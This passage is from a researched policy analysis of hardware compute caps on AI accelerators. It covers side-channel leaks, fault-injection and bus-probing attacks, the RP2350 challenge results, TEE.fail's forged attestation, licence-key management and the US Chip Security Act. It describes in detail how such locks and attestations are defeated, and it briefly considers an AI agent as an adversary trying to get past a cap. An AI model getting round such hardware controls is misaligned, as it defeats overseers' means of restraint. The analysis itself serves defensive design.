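| Mining limiter | The driver, the card's firmware and the chip together | NVIDIA's own driver removed it in 2021; outside software defeated it on most cards in 2022 |
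| Intel On Demand | Hardware that checks a signed activation file | No publicly known bypass |
| Radeon HD 6950 | Largely the card's firmware | Owners installed another model's firmware |
| H100's disabled cores | Settings fixed during manufacture | No publicly known way to restore them with software |

These cases suggest that a limit is safer when hardware enforces it without help from the driver. They are too few and too different to give a failure rate for AI compute caps. Public records may also miss successful attacks, because miners had a reason to share or sell a bypass, while a government that defeated a compute cap would probably keep it secret. But a gaming card is a poor guide to how secure a cap could be if a chipmaker designed it into a data-centre accelerator from the start and tested it thoroughly.

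### Leaks that no permission flag covers

A permission flag controls which software can read data, but it does not hide the side effects of using that data, such as how long an operation takes. *GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) describes a leak of this kind in Intel's Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX), a small AI accelerator inside some Xeon processors.

AMX saves energy by turning off in stages when idle. A matrix multiplication takes about 50 clock cycles if a program has just used AMX, but up to 20,000 if the circuits have to power back on. An attacker who can run a program on the same processor core can therefore time a multiplication of their own to tell whether another program has used AMX recently.

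Timing AMX can reveal information about models that do different amounts of work for different inputs. Some models stop early when they are confident of an answer, and they tend to be more confident about examples from their training data. Kalyanapu and colleagues tested a 24-layer language model that could stop after 12 layers. By timing AMX, they determined with 81% accuracy whether an example had been in the model's training data, without seeing its answers.

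Another experiment used a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each input to only some of its parts, called experts. When two experts differed by at least eight layers, the attack identified the active one every time. Accuracy fell to 69% with a difference of three layers, and was no better than guessing with a difference of two layers. The test models were very small, and the mixture-of-experts model was trained on only 784 sentences, so the accuracy could be quite different for a leading commercial model.

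In NC State University's *Hardware Vulnerability Allows Attackers to Hack AI Training Data*, Kalyanapu describes the attack as a privacy attack, which infers facts about a model's data rather than stealing something stored in memory. It did not recover model weights. A wrapper like AKER's would not stop it, because the attacker never requests a forbidden address.

However, the same timing signal can carry stolen data if the victim's software has a separate flaw that makes its behaviour depend on a secret in memory. Kalyanapu and colleagues sent 8-bit secrets over a busy network this way, at about one bit every 15 seconds. At that rate, a 256-bit weight key would take 64 minutes to send, and a terabyte of weights about 3.8 million years.

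Each defence either uses more power or slows programs. Keeping AMX fully powered removes the timing difference but uses up to 12% more power. Keeping it in its coldest state uses no extra power but makes programs up to 35% slower. The operating system can also return AMX to the same state whenever it switches between programs. This slows programs by less than 2% when the system switches fewer than ten times a second, but by about 30% at 1,000 switches a second. Lenovo released a firmware update in June 2024 that blocks the most serious forms of the attack on its servers.

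Kalyanapu and colleagues tested only AMX, but they expect that other accelerators with similar power-saving features, including GPUs, could leak in the same way. A compute cap could create a new leak. If two customers shared an accelerator and could both read its remaining allowance, each could work out how much the other was computing. The chip should show each customer only their own use, and a reviewer should check whether the throttle's effect on speed reveals the same information.

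## Testing the limit against physical attack

A proof that software cannot reopen a lock assumes that the chip's circuits work as designed, which they do only within a certain range of voltage, temperature and clock speed. Someone with physical access to the chip can push it outside that range, attach instruments to its wires, or cut the wires. A closed lock bit may then flip, or the boot code may skip the instruction that closes it.

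The owner of a smuggled accelerator can carry out all of these physical attacks, but a remote intruder or an AI agent can carry out almost none of them. One exception is Plundervolt, which Ansari lists among the attacks on SGX, Intel's protected mode for programs. Plundervolt caused errors by lowering the processor's voltage through a software setting. A reviewer should therefore check that software cannot change any setting that would push the lock's circuits out of their working range.

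### Four kinds of attack

*Fault injection* briefly disturbs a chip to cause an error that helps the attacker. A dip in voltage can make a processor skip the instruction that rejects a bad signature, or misread a fuse. *The Weight of a Bit* (2026) describes an electromagnetic version, in which a generator sends a pulse of 200 to 500 volts through a small coil held over the chip. This method works through the closed package and costs less than a laser, which needs bare silicon. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (2026) describes voltage and electromagnetic faults as affordable, precise and repeatable.

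There is little evidence from large accelerators. *FATCAT* (2026) demonstrates physical faults on two AI devices made for use outside data centres and leaves other hardware to future work. It also points out that error correction in modern chips does not catch every fault.

*Bus probing* records the data passing between a processor and its memory. It is easiest when the memory sits on separate modules that plug into the motherboard. An H100's main memory is inside the same package as the processor, so an attacker would have to open the package to reach the wires between them.

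*Circuit editing* changes the chip permanently. A focused ion beam can cut a wire or deposit a new one, for example to hold the lock on LIMIT open. O'Gara and colleagues report that these machines are getting cheaper. However, Petrie points out that most common ion-beam editors cannot resolve the features on chips made with processes below 7 nanometres.

*Secret extraction* recovers a stored key, by imaging the fuses, probing internal wires, or measuring the chip's power use while it encrypts something.

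| Attack | Equipment | Cost of each further chip | What carries over to thousands of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault injection | Voltage circuit, coil and pulse generator, or laser | Labour, and probably a small circuit left on the board | The timing, but each chip needs a new fault after every reset |
| Bus probing | A recording device, for under $1,000 in one case | Almost nothing, if a stolen key works elsewhere | Any key that other machines' checks accept |
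| Circuit editing | Ion beam and imaging laboratory | Expert laboratory time | Only the knowledge of where to cut |
| Secret extraction | Anything from software to an ion beam | Almost nothing for a shared secret, full cost for a unique one | The secret itself, if chips share it |

A thief who wants a model's weights may need to break only one accelerator, while a smuggler who wants to train a large model needs thousands. Ansari considers it economically implausible to edit or probe thousands of chips one by one, even for a state. Modifying circuit boards is easier to scale. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from 2023 of assembly lines that rebuilt gaming graphics cards for AI data centres, and a similar line could fit a glitching circuit to each board.

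Petrie and Aarne find it hard to estimate how much a state would have to spend to break each device. Petrie's main adversary for the off-switch design is a secret project with $1 billion that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips, so it could spend up to about $100,000 on each. That is more than an H100 costs, so such a project would attack the lock only if it could not buy enough unlocked chips.

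### Five ways into a small secure chip

Raspberry Pi tested its RP2350 microcontroller by inviting the public to attack it. According to *Raspberry Pi Shows Confidence in the RP2350's Security Features*, the target was a 128-bit secret in the chip's one-time-programmable memory, protected by a page lock and secure boot, which lets the chip run only signed code. The contest opened in August 2024 with a $10,000 prize. Nobody won in the first month, so Raspberry Pi doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year.

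In January 2025, Raspberry Pi announced four successful entries and paid the full $20,000 for each. Hextree, a security company that Raspberry Pi had hired to test the chip, found a fifth attack. All five required physical access.

| Attacker | Method | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Aedan Cullen | Cut the power to the fuse memory | The chip misread its security settings and turned debugging on |
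| Marius Muench | Voltage glitch | The chip skipped one instruction and ran unsigned code |
| Kévin Courdesses | Laser on the exposed back of the chip | The signature check examined a different piece of data |
| IOActive | Focused ion beam | The beam made the state of the fuses visible |
| Hextree | Two electromagnetic pulses | The boot code failed to lock a page of fuses |

Cullen's attack exploited the way a circuit in the RP2350 reads security settings from fuses at startup, and it needed no mistake by a processor. Close to each important read, the circuit also reads a known number, 0x333333, which a power fault should corrupt, revealing the fault. But the memory can keep returning the last value it read before the power failed. Cullen cut the power just after the chip had read 0x333333, and the chip used that number as its security settings. That value happens to turn off the main processor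 cores and leave a second set running with the debug port open. A compute cap that loaded LIMIT straight from fuses could fail in a similar way, so the designer should choose a known number that would mean "locked" if it ended up in the wrong register.

Hextree's attack on the RP2350 is the most direct warning for a lock that lasts until reset. Before the chip starts its USB bootloader, a boot routine restricts access to the fuses. Hextree could fairly reliably cause faults in two of the routine's instructions, which left a page of fuses unlocked. On an accelerator, the same attack could let the driver start with LIMIT still unlocked. A lock that starts closed would avoid the problem. Code that read the lock back would also help, but an attacker could try to skip that check too.

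IOActive's attack revealed only the OR of two neighbouring fuse bits. A result of 0 means that both bits are 0, but a result of 1 leaves three possibilities. Raspberry Pi suggests storing each secret bit as either 01 or 10. Both pairs give 1, so the attacker learns nothing. IOActive believes that more work with the ion beam could separate the two bits. Its attack would defeat a compute cap only if the secret it revealed helped to unlock the chip, whereas the other four attacks gave the attacker some control over the chip or its fuses.

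The chip's defences against faults were less effective than Raspberry Pi had expected. Its glitch detectors caught many voltage glitches but missed enough to make attacks practical, and the electromagnetic pulses didn't set them off. Random delays in the boot code were supposed to make faults hard to time, but Hextree found that an attacker could measure the delays from outside. Raspberry Pi lowered its estimates of how well the detectors work, how hard it is to cause several faults in a row, and how much a laser attack costs.

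#### What Raspberry Pi changed

Owners could immediately block Muench's and Hextree's attacks by burning fuses that disable the affected functions, such as updates over USB. Blocking Cullen's and Courdesses's attacks required a revised chip, called A4. CNX Software's *Raspberry Pi RP2350 A4 stepping fixes E9 GPIO Erratum, glitching bugs* (2025) covered it in July. According to Elektor, a new boot ROM fixes the flaws that Muench, Courdesses and Hextree found, and extra circuitry around the fuse memory addresses Cullen's attack. heise online's *Raspberry Pi has revised the RP2350 microcontroller* explains that the manufacturer changed only the metal layers above the transistors, which is simpler than redesigning the whole chip.

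None of this repairs chips already in use. According to Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge*, the company had by then sold over half a million boards in the Pico 2 range, which uses the RP2350. An accelerator with a flaw in its boot ROM would stay vulnerable for as long as its owner kept it.

A second challenge asks entrants to recover a key by measuring the chip as it decrypts firmware. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* reported no winner after almost six months, so the company removed one of the protections to make the task easier. Halfacree's *Raspberry Pi Relaxes the Rules for Its RP2040 Hacking Challenge* gives April 30, 2026 as the new deadline.

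The RP2350 is a cheap chip, and an accelerator maker could spend far more on protection. But the attackers needed only about five months and were competing for $20,000, far less than a few thousand unlocked accelerators would be worth.

### TEE.fail and the borrowed GPU report

The *TEE.fail* attack, which became public in October 2025, targeted the processors that NVIDIA's confidential computing relies on. Chuang, Seto and colleagues built a device that fits between a server's memory module and its motherboard and records everything that passes between them. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000, but they built theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand parts, tweezers and a soldering iron.

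Intel's processors encrypt this traffic, but the encryption is deterministic: the same data written to the same address always looks the same. An observer who cannot decrypt a value can still recognise it when it appears again. The attack used this to steal a signing key:

1. The attackers changed the operating system so that the memory they wanted to watch was on the one channel they could record.
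2. An Intel program that vouches for the machine began to sign a message. To do so, it chose a secret one-time number, k, and wrote a table of intermediate results to memory.
3. The program then used successive pieces of k to choose entries from the table. The attackers matched each encrypted entry it read to one it had written earlier, and so learned that piece of k.

If the table had 16 entries, for example, each match would reveal four bits, and 64 matches would reveal a 256-bit number. With the standard signature method ECDSA, one known k is enough to calculate the permanent key:

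`private key = (s × k − h) / r   (mod n)`

Here r and s are the two halves of the signature, h is a fingerprint of the signed message, and n is a fixed public number. An observer who has the message and its signature knows everything on the right except k.

The stolen key came from a fully updated machine that Intel's system rated as trustworthy. Chuang and colleagues could use it to sign false reports for any computer, including one with no protection.

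*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that a remote checker verifies one report from the processor and another from the GPU. The processor's report is supposed to show that approved software is in charge, and the checker relies on that software to use the GPU it reports. Chuang and colleagues forged the processor's report and presented a genuine GPU report from a different computer, so they did not have to break the GPU. They then ran AI programs without any protection while passing NVIDIA's check.

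If a broker released a weight key after such a check, the key would go to an unprotected machine, and the machine's owner could copy the model. A regulator could also no longer trust an accelerator's reports if they depended on the processor in this way, although the attack would not open a lock on LIMIT.

No fix is coming for the affected processors. AMD states in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that physical attacks are out of scope and that it plans no mitigation. Intel (2025) also maintains that such attacks are out of scope. Chuang and colleagues add that, according to Intel, a microcode update cannot change how the memory encryption works.

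Some services have responded by checking that a server is in a known, secure data centre, or by accepting only listed processors. These checks are a reasonable defence for a developer who chooses where its weights go, but they do not restrain the owner of a smuggled accelerator.

A follow-up from May 2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracts a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan server processors through software alone, without physical access. The attack uses a flaw in how the chip decrypts firmware to run its own code on AMD's security processor, then exploits weak access control in the circuit that reads the fuses. AMD derives the attestation key for each firmware version from this secret, so an attacker who has it can make an outdated machine appear up to date. The security of a secret in fuses therefore depends on the circuit that controls who may read them, and a reviewer should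 examine that circuit as closely as the lock on LIMIT.

### Would thousands of locks be harder to break?

An attacker usually has to succeed only once. Petrie argues that this would change if a chip had thousands of security blocks, each of which stops part of the chip unless the block has a valid licence. An attacker would then have to defeat nearly all of the blocks without damaging the circuits they control.

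The strength of the argument depends on whether the attacker has to beat the blocks all at once. Suppose a chip has 10,000 blocks and a glitch has a 1% chance of making any one of them accept a false licence. The chance that a single glitch opens every block is:

`0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000`

But a block that has accepted a false licence keeps its allowance until it runs out or the chip loses power. If a disturbance to the shared power supply reached every block, each glitch would open about 1% of those still closed. After m glitches, the number still closed would be:

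`10,000 × 0.99^m`

This falls to one block after about 916 glitches, or around 15 minutes at one per second. The calculation favors the attacker by assuming that the glitches never crash the chip and always go undetected. Having many blocks therefore provides much less protection if an attacker can open them a few at a time.

Petrie suggests putting a glitch detector in each block to reset that block's allowance. It might be better if any detector could clear the allowances of the whole chip. If the detectors caught one glitch in 20, the chance of 916 undetected glitches in a row would be less than 1 in 10²⁰. But a false alarm would then stop a legitimate owner's chip until new licences arrived.

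Another of Petrie's defences is to have each block check its licence after a random delay, so that one glitch cannot disrupt every check. Hextree's measurements on the RP2350 are evidence against this defence, but reading the separate delays of thousands of blocks at once should be much harder than reading one.

#### What the blocks have in common

In the main design, the blocks would also share public keys, which are wired into their circuits. The chip would hold no secret to steal, but anyone who stole a matching private key could unlock every block on every chip that used it. Petrie proposes different keys for different batches of chips. Because the public key is part of the circuit, however, each batch would need its own version of the manufacturing masks, and nobody could change the key on chips already sold if the private key were stolen.

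One variant of the block avoids random numbers by burning a fuse for each licence it uses. Burning a fuse takes a high voltage, which would probably come from a circuit that several blocks share. An attacker who disabled that circuit could prevent fuses from burning and use one licence repeatedly. Petrie acknowledges this weakness, and Cullen's attack shows that interfering with a fuse memory's power supply is practical.

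An attacker might also find a route through the chip that no block controls. Petrie proposes auditing the layout to ensure that several blocks guard every path. But a large accelerator can work with some of its parts disabled, as the H100 does, so the attacker may not need to unlock the whole chip. A smuggler who unlocked half the cores, along with the connections they share, would still have a valuable chip.

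A design error in one block would be repeated in every identical copy, so Petrie would mix several designs. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors per block leave enough room for glitch detectors and protection against power measurements. There seems to be room for larger blocks, since 10,000 blocks five times as large would still take up only about 2.5% of an H100's transistors.

Redundancy therefore seems most useful against circuit editing, where the attacker must edit each block separately. It helps less against glitches that reach the whole chip, and not at all against a stolen licence key. Nobody has published a test of a chip with such blocks.

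### One sealed processor

FlexHEG puts the checks in one guarantee processor inside a sealed enclosure. Petrie and Aarne describe walls with a fine wire mesh whose electrical properties change if someone drills through it. Other sensors could detect lasers, radiation, odd voltages and sudden changes in temperature. A battery would keep the sensors running while the accelerator was unplugged.

When the sensors detect an attack, the enclosure could erase its keys or destroy the accelerator. To destroy it, the enclosure might discharge a capacitor into the chip, burn thousands of fuses, or ignite a thin layer of reactive metal powder. Erasing the keys protects secrets, but enforcing a compute cap requires disabling the chip.

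Similar enclosures already protect small cryptographic devices. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025, four products from IBM and Private Machines held the highest rating under the US standard FIPS 140. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, though researchers had broken an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne still think a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures.

Accelerators are harder to seal because they produce so much heat, up to 1,200 watts for an NVIDIA B200. Either air or liquid has to pass in and out of the enclosure, or the heat has to pass through a thin wall. Accelerators also break down, and an enclosure that nobody may open would turn some simple repairs into replacements. Meta's Llama 3 training run had 466 interruptions in 54 days on 16,000 H100s, and confirmed hardware problems caused most of the unexpected ones.

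An enclosure lets the designer concentrate the defences in one place, but it also gives an attacker a single target. If it holds eight accelerators, one break-in removes the limit on all eight. Ansari still prefers enclosures for agreements between countries because Petrie's blocks lie exposed across the chip. A designer could also combine the two by putting chips with Petrie's blocks inside an enclosure, so that an attacker who got through the wall would still face thousands of blocks.

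### Tamper-proof or tamper-evident?

No known design can keep out every attacker, so researchers disagree about what standard to aim for. O'Gara and colleagues define *tamper-proof* hardware as hardware that no relevant attacker has the abilities and budget to alter. *Tamper-evident* hardware can be altered, but an inspector can quickly and cheaply detect the change. *Tamper-respondent* hardware reacts to an attack, for example by deleting its keys.

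Ansari argues for tamper-evidence, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors look for signs of cheating. Under this standard, breaking the lock should cost companies and criminal groups more than obeying the rules, and a state that breaks it should leave traces. Tamper-evident enclosures are also easier to build because they probably need no battery or self-destruct mechanism.

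Random inspection makes this approach strong against large-scale cheating. If a fraction f of the chips have broken seals and an inspector examines m chips at random, the chance of finding at least one is approximately:

`1 − (1 − f)^m`

Suppose a country has 10,000 accelerators and tampers with 500 of them. An inspector who checks 60 has a 95% chance of catching it. If the country tampers with only 100, the inspector has to check about 300 for the same chance. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that some old seals could be defeated without leaving a trace, but doing so on hundreds of machines under camera surveillance would be difficult.

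The argument for a stronger standard is that evidence of tampering matters only if someone sees it and the cheater cares about being caught. A smuggler will not invite inspectors. A government that openly abandons a treaty is no longer trying to hide its violations, so Petrie and Aarne conclude that a commitment about future use needs hardware that disables itself. Inspection also works poorly against weight theft. If a thief opened one accelerator out of 10,000, an inspector who checked 300 would have only a 3% chance of finding it, and the thief would already have the model.

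Tamper-proofing, the stronger standard, is further from being ready. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) lists tamper-proofing for chips and for server enclosures among the problems that still need research. Self-destruct mechanisms, unlike seals, could also destroy working chips in a false alarm. If this happened to one accelerator in 1,000 each year, an owner of 100,000 would lose 100 a year.

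Tamper evidence looks like the better first goal for declared data centres that inspectors can visit. For smuggled chips, the realistic aim is tamper resistance that makes each chip expensive to unlock, even if it can't stop every attacker. This requires a design in which no single stolen secret or signing key would unlock thousands of chips at once.

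## Who may lift the limit, and how to check that it is on

If a chip accepts licences, somebody holds the private key that signs them, and a thief who copies that key can unlock every chip that accepts its signatures. Any other legitimate way of raising a limit, such as a password or a controlled reset, also makes whoever controls it a target.

### Four ways out

| Way out | Who can raise the limit | What an attacker needs | What an honest owner risks |
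|---|---|---|---|
| None (burnt fuses) | Nobody | A physical attack on each chip | A mistaken or outdated limit is permanent |
| Reset | Whoever can restart the chip and choose its first code | The same control | Little |
| One signer | The holder of one private key | That key | The signer loses the key, goes offline or refuses |
| Several signers | An agreed number of key holders together | That many keys | Too many signers are unavailable at once |

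A limit set by burning fuses has no key to steal, but this method suits only a limit that nobody will need to change. Ansari notes that the computation used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, a cap set as a share of a current leading training run would be 256 times too low after four years.

A limit that a reset removes could restrain an AI agent that cannot restart the accelerator, but not the owner of a smuggled chip.

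The simplest way to allow changes to the limit is to have a single party sign them. Chip owners already depend on a similar arrangement, because NVIDIA signs its GPUs' firmware. Someone who stole that signing key could probably write firmware that disables the GPUs. A key for signing licences would be more exposed to theft, because the issuer would need to use it constantly.

The usual protection is to keep a master key in a safe and use it to authorise temporary keys for daily work. If someone steals a temporary key, the issuer replaces it and sends chips a message to reject the old one. That message reaches a chip only if the owner passes it on, which a smuggler would not do, and a chip without a trustworthy clock cannot detect that a key has expired. The stolen key could therefore keep unlocking smuggled chips for years.

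Several signers make theft harder. Suppose five organisations each hold a key, and a licence needs any three signatures. If each key has a 2% chance of theft in a year, and the thefts are independent, the chance that thieves get at least three is:

`10 × 0.02³ × 0.98² + 5 × 0.02⁴ × 0.98 + 0.02⁵ ≈ 0.008%`

With one signer, the chance would be 2%. Using a group of five also reduces failures caused by absences. If each organisation is unreachable 5% of the time, the group lacks enough signers about 0.1% of the time, compared with 5% for a single signer. Requiring all five signatures would raise the failure rate to 23%. These figures would be much worse if all five organisations kept their keys in the same model of signing device, since one flaw could expose every key.

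Ansari describes a proposal by Petrie and colleagues for licences that need approval from all, or a majority, of a group of governments. If approval had to be unanimous, any one government could stop everyone's chips by declining to sign. A majority rule would remove that veto but let a bloc cut off a rival. Ansari rates multi-party control of training runs as speculative. Nobody has built a prototype, or settled who would choose the signatories or what should happen when one does not respond.

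### When permission does not arrive

Losing a private signing key can be as bad as having it stolen. In Petrie's design, the manufacturer wires the public key into the chip. If the signer lost the matching private key, each chip would run until its allowance ended and then stop for good. A backup copy prevents this but gives thieves another target. The manufacturer could instead wire in a second public key, split the matching private key among several organisations, and have the chip accept only small allowances signed with it.

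The signature method may also fail. Petrie's blocks use ECDSA, which a large quantum computer could break. Ansari cites a warning from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, that replacing an outdated method built into hardware means replacing the hardware.

Broken connections force a choice about how long licences last. If an operator regularly tops up each chip to a full allowance, the time it can survive without a connection is at least:

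`reserve = length of a full allowance − time between renewals`

With 30-day allowances and weekly renewals, an honest operator always has at least 23 days in reserve. A smuggler who diverts a freshly renewed chip can use it for 30 days. Shorter allowances reduce both the operator's reserve and the smuggler's period of use.

This reserve disappears if losing power erases the allowance, as it does in Petrie's design. A storm that cut both the power and the network would leave the chips unusable even after the power returned. One remedy is to let unlicensed chips run slowly. At 1% of full speed, the level in the offline-licensing scheme, 10,000 chips could do the work of 100. That would be enough for repairs and some essential services, but of little use for training a leading model.

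Another remedy is an emergency allowance that needs no signature. Each chip could have three fuses, and burning each one would allow 72 hours of full-speed use. A hospital or power company could then keep working while it contacted the issuer. A smuggler could also use the fuses, gaining a total of nine days at full speed per chip. On 10,000 H100s, that is enough for most of a 10²⁵-operation training run, so a designer worried about large stolen clusters should make the allowance slower or shorter.

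#### Turning the limit into a weapon

An attacker may want to stop other people's accelerators instead of lifting the limit on their own. How much a stolen key helps depends on which messages the chip accepts. Petrie's blocks accept licences that add to the allowance but no message that takes it away, so a thief could use the licence key to unlock chips but not to shut them down. FlexHEG lets authorised parties change a chip's rules after sale, so a thief with their keys might be able to send a rule that forbids all work.

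Chips that accept only additions are still vulnerable to an attacker who blocks the licences. An intruder with administrator rights could reset every accelerator in a cluster and then cut the cluster's connection to the issuer. An attack on the issuer's own servers would affect many more owners, though those with a reserve would have time to respond. For most purposes, this risk seems more acceptable than that of a command that can disable thousands of chips at once. Without such a command, however, the issuer cannot immediately stop a chip it knows to be stolen.

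### What a signed report can prove

A regulator or model developer usually cannot inspect the lock directly and has to rely on attestation. For the LIMIT register that holds an accelerator at 40 out of 100, a useful report would contain:

| Item | What the outsider learns |
|---|---|
| The outsider's own random challenge | The chip signed the report after receiving the challenge |
| Chip identity | Which chip signed it |
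| Firmware versions since the last cold reset | Whether a version with a known flaw has run |
| Lock state and the value of LIMIT | Whether the limit is 40 and software can change it |
| Rollback counter | Which old firmware the chip will refuse |
| Reset count and type of last reset | Whether the lock could have opened since the previous report |
| Debug and life-cycle state | Whether someone could bypass the lock through a debug port |

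Without the challenge, an owner could save a report made while the limit was on, remove the limit, and keep sending the old report. Its signature would still be valid. With a new challenge each time, the saved report fails because it contains the wrong number.

Even a fresh report describes only one moment, but with an until-reset lock, two reports can cover the time between them. Suppose reports on Monday and Friday both show a closed lock, a limit of 40 and a reset count of 17. Only a reset can open the lock and none has occurred, so the limit stayed at 40 between the two reports. If Friday's count were 19, the outsider would need to know what ran after each of the two resets. This reasoning works only if the count rises at every event that opens the lock, including a loss of power to one block of the chip.

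If firmware copies the lock bit into the report, hostile firmware could write "closed" regardless of the bit's true value. A signing key tied to the firmware's fingerprint, like the H100's, would expose altered firmware but not approved firmware that an attacker took over later. A circuit that reads the lock bit directly into the report would be safer.

No attestation report can show that the lock covers every path to the resource, or that nobody has edited the circuit with an ion beam. A genuine GPU report can also accompany a forged processor report, as in the *TEE.fail* attack. Attestation also reveals little about the purpose of a computation. Ansari quotes Heim and colleagues' judgment that workloads cannot yet be checked in detail without seeing the customer's code or data.

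A smuggler can simply send no report. To notice a missing report, the outsider needs a list of every chip that should be reporting. Ansari considers a registry of chips feasible in the near term.

### The dispute over kill switches

In the summer of 2025, China's cybersecurity regulator summoned NVIDIA over alleged security risks in its chips. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reported the response from David Reber Jr., the company's chief security officer. His August statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, also addressed American policymakers who wanted controls that could disable GPUs remotely. He wrote that NVIDIA's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors".

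#### A gift to hackers

Reber argued that a built-in off-switch creates a single point of failure that hostile actors could exploit. This objection is serious when one key can stop chips on command, but weaker when a chip accepts only additions to its allowance and several organisations share the power to sign them. Even so, if those organisations stopped issuing licences, every chip that depended on them would eventually stop or slow down.

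Supporters of licensing also propose open designs. Ansari reports that Petrie and colleagues recommend OpenTitan or Caliptra for FlexHEG's guarantee processor so that the public can audit its logic. An open design is a good answer to the fear of a hidden backdoor if someone also checks that finished chips match it, but it does not protect the signing key.

#### The Clipper chip

Reber's historical example was the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. It encrypted communications but let the government decrypt them with stored keys. Researchers found flaws in it, and NVIDIA argues that the backdoor also undermined users' confidence.

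The Clipper chip is an imperfect comparison, because a compute cap doesn't need to give anyone access to a customer's data. It is still a warning for supporters of a cap, because the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed in 1994 that a user could keep the chip's encryption while defeating the government's access. The owner of a capped accelerator would look for a similar workaround.

#### Who controls the machine

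NVIDIA compared a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. Reber accepted optional features such as remote wiping on a phone, because the user controls them. He also noted that NVIDIA's GPUs are in MRI scanners and air-traffic radar systems.

Lawmakers can address the concern about medical and safety equipment by exempting it, and the main US bill on chip tracking covers only products for data centres. Disclosure and consent at the time of sale would address part of the concern about control. But a cap that the owner could switch off would not restrain the owner, so no design can fully satisfy both sides.

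#### Chinese regulators' questions

China's regulator asked whether tracking features could serve as backdoors into secure systems. NVIDIA denies this. TRT World reports that security specialists think location checks can protect the chip and its customers' data. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* adds that checks based on signal delay don't require a kill switch or a backdoor.

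Those replies apply to tracking, but if the US government could withhold the licences a chip needs to run, a Chinese buyer would be right to see this as foreign control. Ansari expects many states to reject remote disabling and calls the main objection to it political. Shared control might make remote disabling more acceptable, but nobody has worked out the details.

#### "Untested" technology

In July 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade groups asked Congress to fully review whether tracking was technically feasible before requiring it. In March 2026, the association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026).

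The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group, replied that prototypes already run on H100s. It called the demand for proof at global scale a Catch-22, because the industry also opposed deployment. Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat from Illinois, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had said in private, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment.

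NVIDIA has since widely deployed a tracking tool, so the objection looks out of date for location checks, but it still applies to a hardware compute cap.

#### Driving customers away

Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), whose author served in Congress, compares chip tracking to a 1998 law that put commercial satellites under ITAR, the export rules that cover missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling "ITAR-free" satellites without American parts. The article warns that AI customers could likewise avoid American chips, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

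The satellite case is good evidence that export rules can backfire. The Huawei figure is weaker evidence about tracking, because those sales were in China, where US controls already keep out the best American chips. Transformer reported in 2025 that Chinese chips were still far behind in quality and scale. A compute cap would give buyers a much stronger reason to switch than a location check would, because the cap could stop their chips from working.

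Supporters hope that security features will also open markets. *Chip Security Act* (2025), a draft from Rep. Huizenga's office, suggests that chips with these mechanisms could qualify for larger and faster shipments to partner countries.

### The Chip Security Act

Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. A House committee approved it 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). By November, the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the act, according to The Korea Times's *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

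On December 3, Senator Tim Scott gave congressional leaders the last approval they needed to include the Act in the final defence bill. The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs* described the Act as requiring location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. In early December, negotiators had not yet released the final text, and Congress still had to pass it.

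A detailed version of the measure from June is far from a compute cap. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would let the Commerce Department accept on-site audits, signed statements from trusted companies, or location checks by software or firmware. It states that the section does not direct the department to require a kill switch, a geofence (a restriction on where a chip works), or physical changes to hardware for location checks. It also excludes chips inside the United States.

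This wording does not instruct the department to require an off-switch, but it does not ban one either. The department would also have to study possible improvements, including ways to prevent tampering and unauthorised use, and could later make some of them compulsory. Those studies could conceivably lead to a stronger hardware mechanism, though it would be legally contentious because of the limits on what the section directs.

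The June text also addresses some of the industry's objections. An early version gave 180 days for implementation, but Huizenga's text allows 210 days for a study of feasibility and costs, and a year for the final rule. The department could waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that running the programme would take ten more government employees and $12 million through 2031.

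#### How a location check works

A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, and the chip signs a reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance:

`greatest distance = 300 km per millisecond × (delay ÷ 2)`

If a chip replies to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 4 milliseconds, it is at most 600 kilometres away, so it cannot be in China. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer. The check would fail if someone extracted the chip's identity key and gave it to a computer near the server.

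Ansari cites a cost estimate of less than $1 million over several years, using several dozen servers. Another estimate, in Transformer, is $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, for 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each. Both are small compared with the sums in the smuggling cases described earlier. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026) reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a US research centre, found this method the cheapest of the Act's options.

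#### Foster's licence bill

The Act would help authorities find a diverted chip but not turn it off. Foster, one of its sponsors, plans a stricter bill for 2027. According to Newsroom America, that bill would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, and each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting.

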